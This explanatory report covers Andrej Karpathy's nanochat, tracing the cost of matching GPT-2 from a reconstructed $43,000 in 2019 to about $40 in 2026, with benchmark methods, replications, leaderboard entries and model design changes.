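# Karpathy's nanochat and the cost of training a small ChatGPT-like model

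## What GPT-2 cost in 2019 and how a match is measured

nanochat is open-source code for building a small chat model of the ChatGPT kind, from raw text to a working chat page. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and later head of AI at Tesla, released it on 13 October 2025. The programmer Simon Willison, describing it on his weblog, put it at around 8,000 lines of code, most of them Python, and about $100 for a four-hour run on a rented server. Karpathy's yardstick for the larger runs is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. He estimates that OpenAI's training run cost about $43,000, and by March 2026 nanochat could match the model for roughly $40. The 2019 price is an outside reconstruction, though, and what counts as matching GPT-2 depends on the test.

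### Tokens, parameters and rented hours

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model is a long list of numbers called parameters. It uses these and the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. Training repeatedly adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next.

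In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, the model trains on billions of tokens of general text, mostly web pages. This produces a base model, which can continue a passage but has not learned to hold a conversation. Finetuning then trains the model further on a smaller set of examples, which for nanochat are conversations and test-style questions. The original GPT-2 had no finetuning stage, so any like-for-like comparison with it is between base models.

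Most of this arithmetic runs on graphics processors (GPUs), which cloud companies rent out by the hour. Karpathy's standard machine is an 8xH100 node, a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips that rents for about $24 an hour. A run costs the number of hours it takes times the hourly rate.

How many hours a run needs depends on its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in it. A simple rule gives a good approximation:

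training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. As a token passes through the model, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many operations, or four.

The rule doesn't determine how to divide a budget between a bigger model and more text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and training text should grow in proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which beat a model four times its size that had used the same compute. The ratio is a rule of thumb that varies with the data, the design of the model and which parameters one counts.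 Karpathy later measured about 10.5 for nanochat.

At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters (Karpathy rounds this to 1.6 billion) would train on 30 billion tokens, which takes about 2.7 × 10^20 operations. OpenAI's 40 gigabytes of text held roughly 10 billion tokens, by the rule of thumb that a token is about four characters of English. Training on 30 billion tokens would therefore mean about three passes through the data. OpenAI did not publish how many passes it made.

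### The 2019 bill

Nor did OpenAI publish a price. Its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), covers the model's size and its 8 million web pages of training text, with nothing on hardware, training time or cost. The $43,000 comes from a single multiplication, which Karpathy repeats in *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, his post of early 2026:

32 TPU v3 units × 168 hours × $8 = $43,008

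A TPU is a processor that Google designed for machine learning and rents out through its cloud service. Karpathy cites two sources for the sum, a 2019 Reddit thread and a model card (a page describing a published model) on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The two are hardly independent, because Hugging Face's staff credit the card's figures to one of GPT-2's authors, writing on Reddit. The card, added through Marissa's *Add model card*, lists "32 TPUv3 chips" and 168 hours, or one week. In Hugging Face's *GPT-2*, the card for the smallest version, the staff say that the larger model was trained on 256 TPU v3 cores and that OpenAI had not disclosed how long training took. The one-week figure therefore comes from an informal remark by someone in a position to know.

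The multiplication appears in sharemywin's *Ask HN*, a Hacker News discussion where a commenter pasted in two earlier posts. In the first, a Twitter user took the hardware to be 256 TPUs at $8 an hour each, or $2,048 an hour in total. The estimate began as a question in the second, from the Reddit thread, where a user corrected the count to 32 TPUs and asked whether the sticker price would then be "32 * 24 * 7 * 8 = $43k?"

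The cost was either $43,000 or eight times as much, depending on what the $8 an hour bought. Google Cloud's July 2020 price list, *Cloud TPU*, gives $8.00 an hour as the price of a single TPU v3 device. Each device is a board with four chips and eight cores, according to TechTarget's *Google's Cloud TPU v2, v3 Pods accelerate ML training* (2019). Google also listed a linked group of 32 cores at $32 an hour, which is the same rate per core. If a device is counted this way, the three ways of counting OpenAI's hardware agree.

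| Unit | Number | List price per hour | Total per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device | 32 | $8 | $256 |
| Chip | 128 | $2 | $256 |
| Core | 256 | $1 | $256 |

This also explains the $256 an hour that news stories such as 3DTested's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672* give as GPT-2's training cost. Karpathy and Hugging Face both write "chips" when they should write "devices". If OpenAI had used 32 chips, training would have cost about $10,750 at list price.

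OpenAI's actual cost is unknown. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud TPU pricing*, customers could not combine separate devices on one job. To use 256 cores together, they needed a slice of a larger cluster, called a "pod", which required special quota or a one- or three-year commitment. Google opened pods to the public only in May 2019, three months after the GPT-2 announcement, so OpenAI must have had some private arrangement. Google also charged separately for the ordinary server that controls the TPUs. But the 2020 price list also includes a rate of $2.40 an hour for devices that Google could reclaim at any moment, and at that rate the same week would cost about $12,900.

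The sum leaves out salaries and every trial run and failed attempt. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* gives the same warning about its own estimates, which cover only the compute for the final run. One Hacker News commenter wanted to multiply by 10 or 100 to allow for tuning, but offered no evidence for either number. The narrow figure is fairer for a comparison with nanochat because Karpathy's prices also leave out his own experiments.

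Two other figures from 2019 are similar. The day after OpenAI's announcement, the teaching and research group fast.ai published an estimate based on different inputs in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019). OpenAI's previous model had taken eight GPUs a month, and GPT-2 had ten times the parameters, so the estimate assumed 80 GPUs for a month. Ten rented servers at $7.34 an hour would cost about $50,000, perhaps double with trial and error. That August, the makers of OpenGPT-2, an independent replication, gave their cloud costs as about $50,000. The first figure relies on a guess about hours and the second describes a different run, so they support little more than the order of magnitude.

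Google rated a TPU v3 device at 420 trillion operations a second, so 32 of them could perform at most about 8 × 10^21 operations in a week. That is about thirty times what a model of this size needs under Chinchilla's ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter. Even at a fifth of top speed, OpenAI would have used six times the Chinchilla amount, presumably by training repeatedly on the same 40 gigabytes of text. If training did take a week, much of the 2019 cost was for computation that a later developer would not have paid for.

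### What counts as a match

A claim to have matched GPT-2 needs a test score to support it, because copying the model's size and hardware does not reproduce its ability. In 2019 Connor Leahy, then a student in Munich, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter copy for about a week on a TPU pod that he described in his *Addendum* as more powerful than OpenAI's machine. The copy scored far worse than the original.

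Karpathy chose CORE, which Jeffrey Li and colleagues introduced in 2024 in the DataComp-LM (DCLM) paper, a study of how to select training text. They wanted a score that would separate good small models from bad ones, and settled on 22 tests that give a fairly stable signal at that scale. Among them are school science questions (ARC), choosing the likeliest continuation of a passage (HellaSwag) and supplying a passage's missing last word (LAMBADA). Raw accuracies on such tests do not average sensibly, because a model that guesses gets half the answers right on a two-way choice and almost none when it has to produce a word. CORE therefore rescales each one:

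adjusted score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

On the adjusted scale, guessing earns 0 and a perfect result earns 1. In the Winograd Schema Challenge, also one of the 22 tests, the model has to work out which of two things a pronoun refers to. OpenAI reported 70.70% for GPT-2. Chance is 50%, so the adjusted score is (0.707 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.414. (CORE presents the questions in its own format, so GPT-2's score there may differ a little.) The CORE score is the mean of the adjusted scores on all 22 tests. GPT-2's is 0.256525, about a quarter of the way from guessing to a perfect result.

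In his notes on nanochat's *Leaderboard*, Karpathy defines "time to GPT-2" as the time an 8xH100 node needs to train a model that scores above 0.256525, not counting pauses for evaluation and logging.

CORE scores are less precise than six decimal places suggest. In March 2026 Karpathy trained the same model seven times with identical settings and got scores from 0.25119 to 0.26765. The average, 0.25714, was just above GPT-2's score, but three of the runs fell below it. A single run that beats GPT-2 by 0.002 or 0.003 could easily have scored below it instead.

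For that reason he also asks entrants to report bits per byte, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Each token in the text adds a number of bits that depends on the probability the model gave it: 1 bit for a probability of one half, 2 for one quarter, 3 for one eighth. The score is the total number of bits divided by the text's length in bytes (one byte per character in plain English text), and lower is better. A model that gives a probability of one eighth to each four-character token scores 3 / 4 = 0.75 bits per byte. Two models may split the same text into different tokens, and shorter tokens are easier to predict, so dividing by the number of tokens would favor the model with shorter ones. OpenAI also used bits per byte in 2019, reporting 0.93 for GPT-2 on enwik8, a standard sample of Wikipedia.

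Bits per byte is steadier than CORE because every token in a long text contributes to it by degrees. A tiny shift in the probabilities can flip a multiple-choice answer from right to wrong but hardly changes bits per byte. However, a model scores better on text that resembles its training data, so GPT-2, which was trained on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, would be at a disadvantage on a sample of nanochat's data. When Karpathy changed datasets in March 2026, he warned that the new bits-per-byte figures were not comparable even with his own earlier ones. CORE is therefore the test of whether a run has matched GPT-2, and bits per byte is the better guide to which of two nanochat runs on the same data is stronger.

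### Cheaper GPT-2s before nanochat

Karpathy had been reproducing GPT-2 for almost three years by the time nanochat appeared. His nanoGPT, from the turn of 2023, is a short Python training program that could reproduce the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. This took about four days on eight Nvidia A100s, the generation before the H100. nanoGPT covered pretraining and simple finetuning but had no chat page. In April 2024 he followed it with llm.c, which Willison (2024), in *llm.c*, described as just over 1,000 lines of C on top of CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips. By late May llm.c could train the same model in 90 minutes for about $20 (Willison 2024, *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*). The run used 10 billion tokens of FineWeb, a public collection of filtered web text. That is about 80 tokens per parameter, well above the Chinchilla ratio.

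This code led to a speed contest. Keller Jordan, a machine-learning researcher, began speeding up llm.c's Python trainer, which descends from nanoGPT, in a repository he called modded-nanogpt. Entrants train a model to a loss of 3.28 on held-out FineWeb text as fast as possible on eight H100s. (Loss here is prediction error per token. At 3.28 the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 27 equally likely tokens.) They may change the model, the training method and the low-level code, but not the stream of training text. llm.c originally took 45 minutes on that hardware. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the time to 1.43 minutes. Karpathy modelled nanochat's leaderboard on this contest and adopted many of its winning ideas. However, his leaderboard aims to match the largest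 GPT-2 and lets entrants change the training data, which makes a fixed loss unsuitable as the target.

In July 2024, Karpathy used llm.c to train the full-size, 1.6-billion-parameter GPT-2 on one 8xH100 node in 24 hours for $672, or $28 an hour. That was a 64-fold drop from the $43,000 cost five years earlier. He used HellaSwag to test the match and, according to the summary in Best of AI's *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (1.6B)* (2024), cautioned that llm.c was not yet perfectly tuned and that his evaluations were not comprehensive. HellaSwag supplies only two of the 22 scores in CORE, one with worked examples in the prompt and one without, so the $672 model passed a narrower test than nanochat's models have to pass.

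## The October 2025 release and what $100 bought

Karpathy released nanochat under the slogan "The best ChatGPT that $100 can buy". The money pays for one script, speedrun.sh, which runs the stages of training in turn on an 8xH100 node. Karpathy's README for *nanochat* (2025) gives the time for a complete run as 3 hours 51 minutes, so the bill at $24 an hour is:

3.85 hours × $24 = $92.40

Karpathy calls the resulting model d20, after its depth of 20 layers. A layer is one round of processing that every token goes through. Depth is the only size a user has to choose, because the code derives the others from it. At depth 20, the model represents each token as a list of 1,280 numbers, which is 64 times the depth. *nanochat* (HarleyCooper, 2025), a model card on Hugging Face, reports 393 million parameters in the layers. Another 84 million turn tokens into those lists, and 84 million more turn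 the lists into probabilities for the next token. The total is 560,988,160 parameters, a little over a third of GPT-2's.

### From raw text to a chat page

Two days after the release, a user ran the script on the same kind of node and posted the log, with a timestamp for every stage. The times below come from that log, in *nanochat training report* (ffcai, 2025).

| Stage | Data | Time | Cost at $24 an hour |
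|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | 2 billion characters | 1 min | $0.40 |
| Pretraining | 11.2 billion tokens | 171 min | $68 |
| Midtraining | 568,000 examples | 8 min | $3 |
| Supervised finetuning | 21,400 examples | 6 min | $2 |
| Tests, setup and pauses | | 34 min | $14 |
| Total | | 220 min | $88 |

The tokenizer is the program that splits text into tokens, and nanochat builds its own. It starts with single bytes, finds the pair that most often occurs side by side, adds that pair to the vocabulary as a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary has 65,536 entries. On unseen text of the kind the model trains on, nanochat's tokenizer averages 4.86 bytes per token, against 4.63 for GPT-2's, so the same text takes slightly fewer tokens. A sample of code needs 15% fewer tokens than with GPT-2's tokenizer, but a sample of mathematics needs 3% more. Korean text needs almost twice as many tokens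 as with GPT-4's tokenizer.

Pretraining takes most of the time and money. The text is FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages that a filter picked out for educational content, and Willison (2025), in *nanochat*, gives the size of the download as about 24 gigabytes. The script sets the number of tokens at 20 per parameter, the Chinchilla ratio. By the usual rule, the training compute is:

6 × 561 million × 11.2 billion ≈ 3.8 × 10^19 operations

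The script's own count is 3.92 × 10^19 floating-point operations. It excludes the embedding table, where the model only looks up a row for each token, and includes the work of comparing each token with earlier ones. By either estimate, the total is about a seventh of what a GPT-2-sized model would need at the same ratio of training tokens to parameters.

When given a few sentences to continue, the base model from ffcai's run listed the planets in order and gave the right symbols for gold and silver. It named Paris as the capital of France but put it in the south of the country. Given that yesterday was Friday, it wrote that tomorrow will be Monday, and given 5x + 3 = 13, it wrote that x is a factor of 5.

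Midtraining is Karpathy's name for a first round of finetuning. Of its 568,000 examples, 460,000 are conversations from SmolTalk, a public collection written largely by bigger models. Another 100,000 are multiple-choice questions, and 8,000 are school arithmetic problems. Special tokens mark where each speaker's turn starts and ends, so the model learns to answer a message instead of continuing it. It also learns to answer multiple-choice questions with a letter and to use a small Python tool for calculations. Midtraining uses about 400 million tokens, under 4% of the pretraining total.

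Supervised finetuning repeats this training on a smaller set of about 10,000 SmolTalk conversations, 8,000 arithmetic problems and 3,400 school science questions. These figures are rounded, and the total in the log is 20,843 examples. The main change is that each conversation gets its own row, as it will when the model is in use, whereas midtraining packs conversations end to end to fill the model's 2,048-token window.

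An optional last stage uses reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. The model writes several solutions to each problem, a checker compares their final answers with the correct one, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. HarleyCooper says this takes about an hour and a half, which would add $36. Karpathy's time of 3 hours 51 minutes can't include this stage, because ffcai's run skipped it and took nearly as long. But Karpathy's results table includes the stage's score, so producing all the results in it cost closer to $130 than $92.

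A separate command starts the chat page, which looks much like ChatGPT's. The finished model can run without the rented node. Willison ran a copy on a Mac's CPU and thought it would fit on a Raspberry Pi, a single-board computer that costs less than $100.

### What the model scored

Karpathy's results for d20 are below, with the score that guessing would earn.

| Test | Task | Guessing | Base model | After midtraining | After finetuning | After reinforcement learning |
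|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE | 22 tests of a base model | 0 | 0.2219 | – | – | – |
| ARC-Easy | School science, four choices | 25% | – | 35.6% | 38.8% | – |
| ARC-Challenge | Harder school science, four choices | 25% | – | 28.8% | 28.1% | – |
| MMLU | Questions from 57 subjects, four choices | 25% | – | 31.1% | 31.5% | – |
| GSM8K | Arithmetic word problems | 0% | – | 2.5% | 4.6% | 7.6% |
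| HumanEval | Writing short Python functions | 0% | – | 6.7% | 8.5% | – |
| ChatCORE | Average of the five chat tests, adjusted for guessing | 0 | – | 0.0730 | 0.0884 | – |

On CORE, the metric Karpathy himself used, the $100 model scored clearly below GPT-2's 0.256525. HarleyCooper places it between the two largest of the four GPT-2 versions that OpenAI released in 2019, which scored about 0.21 and 0.26. The $100 model could still hold a limited conversation.

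The chat scores are low. The model beat random guessing by three percentage points on ARC-Challenge and by six and a half on MMLU. Some of the changes between training stages are also too small to mean much. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the rise from 6.7% to 8.5% means the model solved 14 problems instead of 11. On GSM8K, which has 1,319 problems, it solved 33 after midtraining, 60 after finetuning and 100 after reinforcement learning. The last gain is more reliable, but the model still got more than 90% of the problems wrong.

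ChatCORE treats the five chat tests as CORE treats its 22. A later model card, *pretraining priors d26 sft* (2026), defines it as mean accuracy above random. For a four-choice test the adjustment is (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75, and the other two scores stay as they are, since guessing earns nothing there. After finetuning this gives:

| Test | Accuracy | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 0.3876 | 0.1835 |
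| ARC-Challenge | 0.2807 | 0.0409 |
| MMLU | 0.3151 | 0.0868 |
| GSM8K | 0.0455 | 0.0455 |
| HumanEval | 0.0854 | 0.0854 |
| Mean | | 0.0884 |

The four-choice scores probably understate what d20 learned in pretraining. In ffcai's run, the base model's adjusted ARC-Easy score in CORE was 0.537, which means it got 65% of the questions right. After finetuning, it got 42% on ARC-Easy as a chat test. CORE checks which answer's full text the model gives the highest probability. In the chat version, the model also has to match the answer to its letter, which small models find hard. The later card shows how much this step matters. Its base model had a CORE score of 0.2485 but got 25.1% on ARC-Easy in the chat format, about the same as guessing, and finetuning raised that to 62.3%.

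Sample conversations show fluent, conversational replies with invented content. Sam Dobson, who trained a d20 on release day, posted on Hacker News that he had asked his model how many legs a dog has. It answered that this was "a great question that has been debated by dog enthusiasts for centuries" and had no one right answer. When Willison asked Dobson's model to tell him about dogs, it introduced itself as a veterinary doctor who had worked with over 1,000 of them. When another user asked it who Willison was, using his Hacker News username, it answered in the first person as a reporter with a reputation for being "merciless and relentless".

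### The larger models

Karpathy's README also describes bigger models, and it mixes runs that he had finished with runs that he was only planning.

| Model | Price | Time | Status in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d20 | $92 | 3.85 hours | Trained, with full results |
| d26 | About $300 | About 12 hours | Said to beat GPT-2 slightly; no score given, "not yet fully supported" |
| $1,000 tier | $1,000 | 41.6 hours | Planned |
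| d32 | About $800 | About 33 hours | Trained; said to outperform GPT-2 |

Moving from d20 to d26 takes three small edits to the script. The user downloads more text, sets the depth to 26, and halves the number of passages each chip handles at once so that the larger model fits in memory. With a width of 64 numbers per layer, as before, a d26 has about 1.08 billion parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, it needs about 3.7 times the compute of a d20, which is consistent with the 12 hours.

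The $1,000 tier began as "a nice round number", equivalent to 41.6 hours at $24 an hour. The model Karpathy actually trained, with a script called run1000.sh, was the d32, which came in below that budget. It has 1.9 billion parameters and trained on 38 billion tokens, using roughly 4.3 × 10^20 operations, eleven times as many as the d20. The README has no results table for the d32. The nearest results are approximate scores for a d30, which *nanochat-d24* (2026), another user's model card, lists as official. They are about 70% on ARC-Easy, 40% on MMLU and 20% on GSM8K. If those scores are right, an extra few hundred dollars bought far more than the d20's scores would suggest, especially on the science questions.

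The public demonstration page ran the d32, which cost eight times as much as the $100 model, so the page did not show how well the $100 model performed.

### Other people's runs

Several users published results from the standard d20 recipe within weeks. Two model cards, *NanoChat Speedrun Model* (2025) and *nanochat Model*, record runs on eight of the older A100s. Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025) also used A100s in *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*, where an ordinary run was the baseline for a study of training on machines that rarely exchange data.

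| Run | Hardware | Time | Bill | CORE | ChatCORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy | 8 H100s | 3h 51m | $92 | 0.2219 | 0.0884 |
| ffcai | 8 H100s | 3h 40m | $88 | 0.2103 | 0.0925 |
| *NanoChat Speedrun Model* | 8 A100s | 8h 14m | $118 | 0.2084 | 0.0854 |
| *nanochat Model* | 8 A100s | 8h 21m | $120 | 0.2087 | 0.1298 |
| Acker and colleagues | 8 A100s | – | – | 0.2065 | 0.1190 |

The $100 price proved reasonably accurate. The A100 runs cost more because those servers rented for $14.32 an hour, 60% of the H100 price, but took more than twice as long. Rental rates for the same chip also vary. *nanochat on instant clusters*, a tutorial from the cloud company Together AI, puts the four-hour run at about $130 on the company's own H100s. HarleyCooper's card gives $250, but that figure was projected partway through a run about four times slower than ffcai's. The card doesn't count as a replication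 because its scores are Karpathy's.

Nobody in the table reproduced Karpathy's CORE score. The other four scores lie between 0.2065 and 0.2103, and a run from late October, *nanochat checkpoints* (2025), got 0.2017. Dobson also reported worse results than Karpathy's and wondered whether he had an "unlucky seed" (the random numbers that training starts from). It seems more likely that Karpathy had a lucky one, since identical runs of his later model differed by as much as 0.016, and his d20 scored about 0.015 above the average of the other five. So $100 probably bought a CORE score of about 0.21 in October 2025. Acker and colleagues write that the reference model outperforms GPT-2 on basic tasks, but no d20 run, including theirs, came close to the full-size GPT-2 on CORE.

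ChatCORE varied much more, from 0.085 to 0.130, and Karpathy's score is near the bottom of that range. The run with the highest ChatCORE in the table had an unremarkable base model. Most of its advantage came from the three four-choice tests, where a model can gain several points on each by getting a little better at matching answers to letters. The late-October run would have scored 0.105 on the same five tests. Its reported score was 0.2517 because nanochat had by then added a sixth test, on spelling, which the model passed 98% of the time.

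### "ChatGPT for $100"

The slogan drew complaints on the day of the release. In huseyinkeles's *NanoChat*, the main Hacker News thread, one commenter called the title "extremely misleading", because the user has to rent a cluster of H100s and the system is "not on-device, and thus not truly $100". Another had expected to get their own ChatGPT that would run at home forever. Others replied that $100 is the cost of training a model from scratch, which takes four hours on about $250,000 worth of rented hardware, and that the resulting model will run on almost anything.

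The replies are right that the run costs about $100 and that the buyer keeps the model. The total also doesn't depend on renting the larger machine. Karpathy says the code gives nearly identical results on a single GPU in eight times the time, so at an eighth of the hourly rate, the bill would be the same. But $100 covers only one successful run. *Porting nanochat to Transformers*, an educational project built on Karpathy's code, estimates that the speedrun costs between $200 and $2,000, depending on the size of the model. It calls this a significant sum for students, who learn by failing a few times.

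The word "ChatGPT" is harder to defend, because nanochat is not comparable to a commercial chatbot in ability, though the label is accurate in that nanochat has the same broad stages and a similar page to type into. Karpathy wrote in the same document as the slogan that "$100 is not enough to train a highly performant ChatGPT clone." He compared talking to the d20 to talking to a kindergartener. He wrote that even the $800 model falls dramatically short of modern models such as GPT-5, makes a lot of mistakes and hallucinates "a ton".

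One sceptic in the thread objected even to the comparison to a kindergartener. He wrote that he had built a basic chatbot from one of Karpathy's earlier models about six years before, and that it had also talked nonsense. He had a point about ability, since a finetuned GPT-2 would have started from a stronger base model than the d20. But anyone who finetuned GPT-2 in 2019 started with a model that OpenAI had already paid to pretrain, while the $92 spent on the d20 includes pretraining.

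## From $300 to about $40 for a GPT-2 match, January 2026 onward

In October 2025 Karpathy expected that matching GPT-2 would take a d26 model and about $300. On 7 January 2026 he published a "miniseries" of models with depths from 10 to 20 that all follow one recipe. Training the whole set took about four hours on an 8xH100 node and cost about $100, according to Blockchain.News' *Nanochat Miniseries v1* (2026). In *Nanochat miniseries (Karpathy's discussion on GitHub)*, Kostov (2026) reposted Karpathy's argument that developers should tune a family of models controlled by a single setting, the amount of compute, because steady improvement across the small models is the reason to trust that an expensive run will work.

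Karpathy also used small models to measure how best to divide a compute budget between model size and the amount of training text. For each of several budgets, he trained models of different depths, giving the deeper ones fewer tokens, and noted which one predicted unseen text best. Wang (2026) describes a version of this sweep with four budgets and six depths, or 24 runs, in a walkthrough of the code.

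As in the Chinchilla study, the best model size and the best amount of text both grew roughly as the square root of compute, so the ratio between them stayed constant. In January Karpathy put that ratio at about 8 tokens per parameter, against Chinchilla's 20. The usual rule for training compute then becomes:

6 × parameters × (8 × parameters) = 48 × parameters²

A model twice as large therefore needs four times the compute. Karpathy later settled on a ratio of 10.5. Documentation hosted by Mintlify explains that this figure is not directly comparable with Chinchilla's because it includes only the parameters in the layers and the output table.

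The miniseries also compared nanochat's CORE scores with those of the GPT-2 models and with estimated scores for GPT-3. Karpathy thought that with more work it should be possible to match GPT-2 for under $100.

### The $73 run

He managed it three weeks later, on 29 January, by training a d24 in 3.04 hours (10,949 seconds), which costs $73 at $24 an hour. The model scored 0.2585 on CORE, just above GPT-2's 0.2565. The October d20 is a useful comparison because it used nearly as much compute.

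| | October d20 | January d24 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters in layers and output table | 477 million | 730 million |
| Training tokens | 11.2 billion | 8.8 billion |
| Tokens per parameter, counted this way | 23.5 | 12 |
| Operations | 3.92 × 10^19 | 4.33 × 10^19 |
| Pretraining time | 171 minutes (ffcai's run) | 182 minutes |
| CORE | 0.2219 | 0.2585 |

Both operation counts come from nanochat's training script, and the same formula reproduces them. For the d24, the parameters account for 3.83 × 10^19 operations and the comparisons between tokens for another 0.50 × 10^19.

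January's model needed about 10% more operations than October's. It scored 0.037 higher than October's, and nearly 0.05 higher than the 0.21 that other people typically got from the d20 recipe. The node performed operations only 3% or 4% faster, so almost all of the improvement came from the model learning more per operation.

Some of the improvement probably came from dividing the budget better between model size and training data. The d20 trained on more than twice as many tokens per parameter as Karpathy's later measurements recommend, so a larger model trained on less text might have done better even in October. The d24 was still deliberately overtrained slightly, at 12 tokens per parameter instead of 10.5, because GPT-2's score falls between what a d24 and a d26 reach at the ideal ratio. Karpathy advises against odd depths such as d25 because the model's other dimensions don't divide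 neatly.

### The design changes

The rest came from changes to the model and training method, most of which Karpathy adapted from the modded-nanogpt contest. He describes them as departures from a conventional design. A few, including the Muon optimizer, had been in nanochat since its release.

An optimizer is the rule that turns the computed corrections into changes to the parameters. The usual one, AdamW, sets the step for each parameter from the history of that parameter's corrections. Muon handles a whole table of parameters at once and evens out the correction so that a few strong directions don't dominate. nanochat uses Muon for the tables inside the layers and AdamW for everything else. The January version also rescales Muon's steps, which Karpathy likened to an older optimizer, Adafactor. A co-creator of NorMuon, a variant of Muon, replied to his post asking him to cite their work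 instead.

Three of the other changes concern attention, the part of each layer in which a token takes in information from earlier tokens.

Value embeddings add to that information. In every second layer, the model looks up an extra list of numbers for each token and mixes it into what the token passes on. The lookup tables add many parameters but almost no arithmetic. Karpathy puts them at about 150 million parameters in a d24, while Wang puts them at about 55% of the model's total. Both figures can't be right for a d24, because 150 million would be less than a fifth of its parameters. If 12 layers each had a table as wide as the model, the tables would hold about 600 million parameters, which is closer to Wang's share.

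Sliding-window attention reduces computation by limiting how many earlier tokens each token is compared with. Three of every four layers cover only the last 1,024 tokens, and the fourth covers all 2,048. This cuts the computation spent comparing tokens by three-eighths. Information from further back can still reach a token through the layers that cover all 2,048.

Flash Attention 3 is a faster program for the same attention calculation, so it does not change the model. It is written for the H100's generation of GPUs and avoids moving intermediate results in and out of the GPU's main memory. On older GPUs, nanochat uses a slower substitute.

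Finally, each layer has two numbers, the per-layer scalars. One scales the token's current representation as it enters the layer. The other mixes back in some of the token's representation from before the first layer. They begin at 1.0 and 0.1, and training adjusts them. Karpathy reports that this improved bits per byte by 0.003 to 0.01 at every model size.

While tuning these scalars, he found a setting that worked best at d20 and concluded that "small-scale tuning doesn't transfer." He writes that many ideas that help a d12 also help larger models, but not all do, so each needs to be checked at full size. The new design caused problems for people who use nanochat as a starting point for their own experiments. One user wrote that the value embeddings "threw a rather large spanner in my works".

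### The leaderboard

Karpathy made the 29 January run the first entry on a public leaderboard. Five more followed within seven weeks.

| Date (2026) | Hours | Cost at $24 an hour | Depth | Training tokens | CORE | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January | 3.04 | $73 | 24 | 8.8 billion | 0.2585 | First entry |
| 2 February | 2.91 | $70 | 26 | 7.8 billion | 0.2578 | 8-bit arithmetic |
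| 5 February | 2.76 | $66 | 26 | 7.6 billion | 0.2602 | Larger batches |
| 4 March | 2.02 | $48 | 24 | 6.9 billion | 0.2571 (mean of 7 runs) | ClimbMix training text |
| 9 March | 1.80 | $43 | 24 | 6.4 billion | 0.2690 (mean of 5 runs) | Changes found by AI agents |
| 14 March | 1.65 | $40 | 24 | 5.8 billion | 0.2626 | More changes found by AI agents |

The CORE score for the last entry comes from a blog post by Apidog, a software company. That entry was still the record on 21 June 2026, when RepoPilot's *karpathy/nanochat* (2026), an automated summary of the repository, listed six entries.

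The times cover only pretraining, not building the tokenizer, finetuning or evaluation. In ffcai's October run, everything other than pretraining took 49 minutes and cost about $20, so the $40 doesn't cover a finished chat model. Karpathy suggests in the *nanochat* README that using a spot instance, a cheaper server that the cloud company can take back at short notice, could cut the cost of a two-hour run from $48 to about $15.

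Besides speed, Karpathy considers whether a change bloats the code or seems too esoteric, and weighs that against the improvement. A change must also work across the whole miniseries, not just at one depth. Contributors must declare any parts with substantial AI input that they did not write or do not fully understand.

The first improvement was to store numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 for most of the model's multiplications. H100s do this arithmetic faster, but the model learns slightly less from each training step. Karpathy used the extra speed to train a larger model, a d26, on less text than is ideal for its size. Training it took 4% less time than training the d24, despite requiring about 11% more operations by the script's formula.

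The next improvement came from the batch size, the number of tokens the model processes between updates to its parameters. Karpathy had chosen about half a million by tuning a d12, but he found that a d26 does better with a million. He then wrote a rule that sets the batch size from the model's depth.

Changing the training text saved far more time than either. The new text was ClimbMix, a collection from NVIDIA, which searched for a good mixture of different kinds of web text. A contributor called ddudek tried it on nanochat and reported the improvement. Karpathy had already tried several replacements for FineWeb-Edu, including text from the DCLM and Olmo projects, but all of them made the results worse. The switch to ClimbMix took 0.74 hours off the record, slightly more than half of the total reduction from 3.04 hours to 1.65.

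### Run-to-run noise

The seven identical runs that showed how noisy CORE is were the ones behind the ClimbMix entry. Karpathy's notes on nanochat's leaderboard list their scores, here from lowest to highest:

0.2512, 0.2537, 0.2549, 0.2568, 0.2573, 0.2584, 0.2677

Three runs fall short of GPT-2's 0.2565, and scores typically differ from the average by about 0.005 (the standard deviation). The first three leaderboard entries were single runs that beat GPT-2 by only 0.001 to 0.004, so any of them might have fallen short on another try. But the second and third entries predicted text slightly better than the first, at 0.7450 and 0.7465 bits per byte compared with 0.7483, so the time savings don't seem to come from weaker models.

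The $48 entry is the least certain match. Its average score beat GPT-2's by only 0.0006, and only because of one unusually good run. The other six runs average 0.2554, which is below GPT-2's score. Bits per byte can't show whether the model matches GPT-2, because the text had changed. It would be fair to call the model about equal to GPT-2.

The $43 entry is much stronger. Its five runs averaged a CORE score 0.0125 above GPT-2's, more than twice the standard deviation of a single run. Karpathy could probably have shortened the training and still passed, but bits per byte had improved only from 0.71854 to 0.71808, and he did not want it to get worse. It is unclear why CORE rose so much when bits per byte hardly changed.

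He also noticed that some random orders of the training files give slightly better results than the default, which is surprising because the documents were already shuffled. An entrant could therefore slightly lower the record time by finding a lucky order, without improving the method.

### Changes found by AI agents

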